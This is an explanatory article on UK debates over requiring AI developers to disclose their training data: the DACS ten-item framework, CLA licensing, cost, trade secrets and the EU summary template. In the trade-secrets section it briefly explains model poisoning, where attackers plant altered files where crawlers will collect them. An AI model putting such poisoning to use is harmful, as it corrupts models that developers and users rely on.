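DACS drew up its framework with PICSEL, another collecting society for visual artists, and the think tank Convocation Research and Design Labs. Selhi told the Communications and Digital Committee that the working group included people who knew how AI companies operate, among them a data scientist who had been a fellow at Bridging Responsible AI Divides, a UK research programme. The resulting document, *Considering Creatives, Copyright and AI*, is dated 8 April 2025. Its subtitle describes it as a response to the government's consultation, but that had closed six weeks earlier, so the document may differ from what DACS submitted.

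According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, the three organisations proposed that developers should publish:

1. the sources and owners of each dataset, including any used to generate synthetic data, with web addresses and descriptions for public online sources
2. details of each work, such as image size, metadata and labels
3. the period in which they collected the data
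4. the location of the dataset
5. the legal basis for taking in and processing each dataset
6. the weighting or percentage that each source contributed to training or fine-tuning
7. the region where they trained the model
8. what they did to comply with UK copyright law, including any opt-outs
9. any third parties that supplied data
10. the kinds of automated tool that gathered the material, such as crawlers, including tools run by others

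Suppose a crawler finds an illustrator's book cover on an online bookshop's website. The web address would show where the developer got the picture, and the collection dates would help show whether the illustrator had objected by then. The training region would indicate whether the illustrator might have a claim in Britain. Getty dropped its main claim against Stability AI because of a problem with the location of training.

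The percentage contribution is harder to interpret. A developer can count how many pictures came from each source, but measuring how much each source influenced the finished model is much more difficult. Even Newton-Rex, who thinks disclosure is easy, accepted that these models are to some extent a black box.

The artist's name would appear only if it had survived in the metadata, so DACS would often need image-recognition software to find its members' pictures. DACS and PICSEL said that individual creators should be able to understand disclosures without legal or technical expertise, but few illustrators could make sense of a file containing billions of web addresses. The trade body techUK warned that exhaustive disclosures could make checking harder for small rights holders. That is a good reason to add a search tool, but it does not justify withholding the list.

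### Why a picture's source affects its licence

Selhi's main argument for disclosure is that DACS needs it to sell licences. Her example was the AI training licence planned by the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA). Serena Dederding of the CLA told the Communications and Digital Committee in December 2025 that the agency aimed to launch it within the next year. The licence would permit training, fine-tuning and systems that look up documents when they answer a question, but only for text. Rights holders would opt in, and DACS and PICSEL, both part-owners of the CLA, had not joined.

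Selhi said they first needed to work out whether the images in a training dataset had come from publications. The CLA licenses copying from books, journals, magazines and some websites. If a developer took the illustrator's picture from a book, a CLA licence could be the natural way to cover it, and DACS could pass on the illustrator's share. If the picture came from the illustrator's own website, DACS might have to license it separately. A gallery visitor's photograph is more complicated because the visitor may own copyright in the photograph while the artist owns copyright in the work it shows.

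The source also affects the fee. Suppose a developer has 10 million pictures and agrees to pay 1p for each one that the CLA can license. The fee would be £20,000 if 2 million came from publications the CLA covers, but £2,000 if only 200,000 did. Without the source data, the CLA could not work out the fee and DACS could not work out its members' share.

This explains why DACS needs some information about sources, but not why it needs all ten items. A school doesn't list every picture it will photocopy before it buys a CLA licence. Selhi said that licensees normally provide much of what DACS was asking for anyway. If so, DACS could ask for it in the contract once a developer had agreed to negotiate.

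Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, raised a related objection when he appeared before the Communications and Digital Committee a week after Selhi. He had read about 36 significant licensing deals in the previous year, most of them in the United States, which has no transparency requirements of this kind. He asked how company boards could have approved the prices if nobody can value a licence without such detailed information.

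The difference is probably that a large publisher or picture agency selling access to its own archive knows what it is selling. DACS wants to license pictures that developers may already have copied from thousands of other places, and only the developers know which ones. Walker acknowledged that smaller rights holders might not be able to make similar deals.

The better argument for a law is that developers have little reason to negotiate while nobody can see what they copied. Newton-Rex said that rights holders currently have to get a model to produce output that reveals their work was in its training data, which takes time and does not always succeed.

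### Disclosure without the exception

Option 3 would have given artists more information in return for letting developers copy their work unless they opted out. Selhi said the government had "sewed together" the two measures, and took this as a sign that ministers were already willing to require disclosure. DACS wants the disclosure without the copyright exception. In its consultation response, the CLA (2025) similarly said the immediate priority should be to make developers publicly disclose meaningful information.

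The Center for Art Law's *Remodelling the UK's Gold Plated Copyright Regime* (2025) pointed out that the government's consultation paper raised the possibility of disclosing specific works and datasets but did not define a minimum standard. The consultation paper also warned that the number of works could cause practical problems for developers, but the article said this objection was unsubstantiated.

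In 2025 Baroness Kidron proposed amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill that would have required disclosure without creating a copyright exception. More than 400 people from the creative industries signed a letter supporting them. AI founders, investors and some academics called the amendments a serious threat to Britain's prospects in AI, and the government refused to introduce the requirements. The Act instead required ministers to report on copyright and AI, which they did in March 2026.

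Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include many of the largest AI developers, thought disclosure would achieve little with or without a copyright exception. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that developers would have to document a lot of legal copying if there were an exception, and that nobody would make disclosures without one because "no one is training here anyway".

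The first half of this argument is weak, because under option 3 artists would still have needed to know whether developers had respected their opt-outs. The second half is a real problem for a duty that covers only training in Britain, so rights holders' organisations want the duty to apply to any company that offers a model in the UK. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association compared this to requiring imported goods to meet British standards.

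Such a rule could tell British artists what was copied abroad, but it would not necessarily get them paid. Buick (2025) argued in *Copyright and AI training data* that transparency requirements alone are not enough. If a developer did all its copying in a country that permits it, an artist might learn that the developer had used 50 of their pictures and still have no claim under UK law. The disclosure could help the artist sue in the United States, where courts are still deciding when training is lawful, or put public pressure on the company.

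### Whether developers could afford it

Developers object first to the amount of data. Roxanne Carter of Google told the Lords inquiry that this level of disclosure would be "too vast, even for Google", and that listing every web address would amount to summarising the internet. Sinclair said it would be the largest regulatory disclosure in history.

Selhi answered that proportionality applies to both sides, because artists receive nothing for work that many AI models are built on. She thought the government could help the two industries develop a cheaper form of disclosure, provided it still made licensing possible. Her argument about who should bear the cost is reasonable, but it does little to establish how large the cost would be. Her openness to a cheaper form also suggests that DACS would accept less than all ten items.

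Newton-Rex addressed the cost more directly. He said developers already record where they get their data so they can train another model a year later without starting from scratch. OpenAI's early research papers named the collection of 7,087 books used to train GPT-1 and listed the top 1,000 web domains used for GPT-2. EleutherAI, a research group, published its entire training dataset, The Pile. When a peer put the claim about records to Sinclair, he called it wrong and said it overlooked what turning such records into a regulatory requirement would involve.

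Checking the records and making them searchable would probably cost far more than storing the web addresses. At about 100 characters each, 5 billion addresses take up roughly 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A trillion would need about 200 times as much space, still a modest amount for a large AI company.

Technology companies also pointed out that Britain has no register of copyright works, so a developer cannot look up who owns each picture. But DACS wanted developers to disclose who owns the datasets, not who owns the copyright in every work in them. Andres Guadamuz, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, thought disclosing every page or asset would be technically demanding but keeping records of the sources was feasible. A minority of techUK's members thought well-designed requirements need not be disproportionately expensive.

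Small companies have a stronger complaint. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition said that start-ups could not possibly provide this much detail, and that British firms often build on models trained in the United States. A company that fine-tunes such a model can't disclose what the original developer has kept secret, but it can list the pictures it added itself. That list would be short if the company used a few hundred works by one artist. Selhi also expects the most valuable licences to be for fine-tuning, so a duty limited to the data each company used itself would still help DACS.

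### Trade secrets and public access

Developers also worry about what competitors and attackers could learn. OpenAI told the Lords inquiry that listing individual works or web addresses would expose trade secrets. Sinclair said start-ups compete by using data in new ways and would lose that advantage if everyone could see it. He also described detailed disclosure as "an instruction manual for poisoning these models". Attackers poison a model by planting altered files where its developer is likely to collect them, so that the model learns something the developer did not intend.

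Selhi doubted that much of the information DACS wanted was a trade secret, since a lot of it concerns where developers got their material, and the source might even have been an infringing site. She also told the Communications and Digital Committee that a developer could disclose the information under a confidentiality agreement, because the disclosure was meant to make a licence possible.

Newton-Rex was more sceptical that training data contains real secrets. He said AI companies mostly use the same data, and that when he was at Stability AI a consultant needed only half a day to list the music datasets the company could probably obtain. He thinks companies hide their training data mainly because they fear lawsuits. This explanation is plausible for large web crawls, but a developer's choice of which pages to keep could still be commercially valuable. Newton-Rex also wants developers to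 disclose the rules they use to filter pages, along with web addresses and access dates, so that an outsider could reconstruct the dataset.

He disagreed with Selhi about confidentiality. He said that unless the information is public, most rights holders, especially individuals, will not be able to get what they need to defend their rights.

Newton-Rex has the better argument on enforcement. A confidentiality agreement could work well between DACS and a company that already wants a licence. It would do little for an artist outside DACS, and it might stop DACS from telling a member that the company had used their work. A developer that refused to negotiate would have no reason to sign one. Selhi's position also differs from the framework, which, as the Lords committee described it, calls on developers to "publish" the ten items. Selhi did not say whether DACS sees confidentiality as a fallback.

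The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee suggested a compromise in which developers would give detailed records to a regulator in confidence, and artists could ask the regulator whether a developer had used their work. This would keep the full records from competitors and could help artists who don't belong to a collecting society. Both secretaries of state indicated they would consider the idea.

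The committee based the compromise on a confidential form in the EU's code of practice for AI, which covers training methods, the types and amount of data, and its sources, such as web crawls or licences. A regulator that knew only that a developer had crawled the web could not tell an illustrator whether a particular book cover was in the dataset. For the compromise to work, Britain would have to require much more detailed records.

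DECaDE proposed a lighter alternative: that developers attest to having used properly licensed data instead of disclosing every detail. That would protect trade secrets, but DACS would have to trust the developer, and the attestation would not show which pictures came from books.

### The EU's public summary

The EU already requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template, wherever they trained the model. Ali told peers she thought the template covered the top 10% of web domains. The template does not require a list of individual works. An illustrator might learn that a developer had crawled a big bookshop's website, but not whether it had copied a particular cover. A small portfolio site might not appear in the summary.

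The Creative Rights in AI Coalition told the Lords inquiry that these summaries are not detailed enough for rights holders to tell whether and how developers used their works. Sinclair considered a summary the only practical form of disclosure, though he thought the EU was struggling to implement its version. Meta and OpenAI advised Britain not to copy it. But the EU requirement is legally binding, and from 2 August 2026 a company that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

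### What Britain has decided

In March 2026 the Lords committee recommended a statutory disclosure duty for large AI developers that would go further than the EU's summary. A regulator would set reporting formats and enforce the rules, and smaller British firms could have lighter requirements. The committee did not name the regulator, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had told it that Ofcom might not have the resources.

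Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the committee that the government was committed to introducing transparency requirements, while Kendall warned that large companies might go on training abroad. According to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*, the government agreed with many of the committee's concerns but wanted to move more slowly and methodically. It chose to review best practice before legislating.

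The Creative Rights in AI Coalition doubted that voluntary disclosure would work, because AI companies have strong incentives not to take part. Alina Trapova had also been very sceptical of the EU's voluntary code, but told peers that companies appeared to be following it. She said that companies that sign the code are presumed to have met their obligations under the AI Act. Following best practice in Britain would not bring that benefit unless Parliament first created a duty to disclose.
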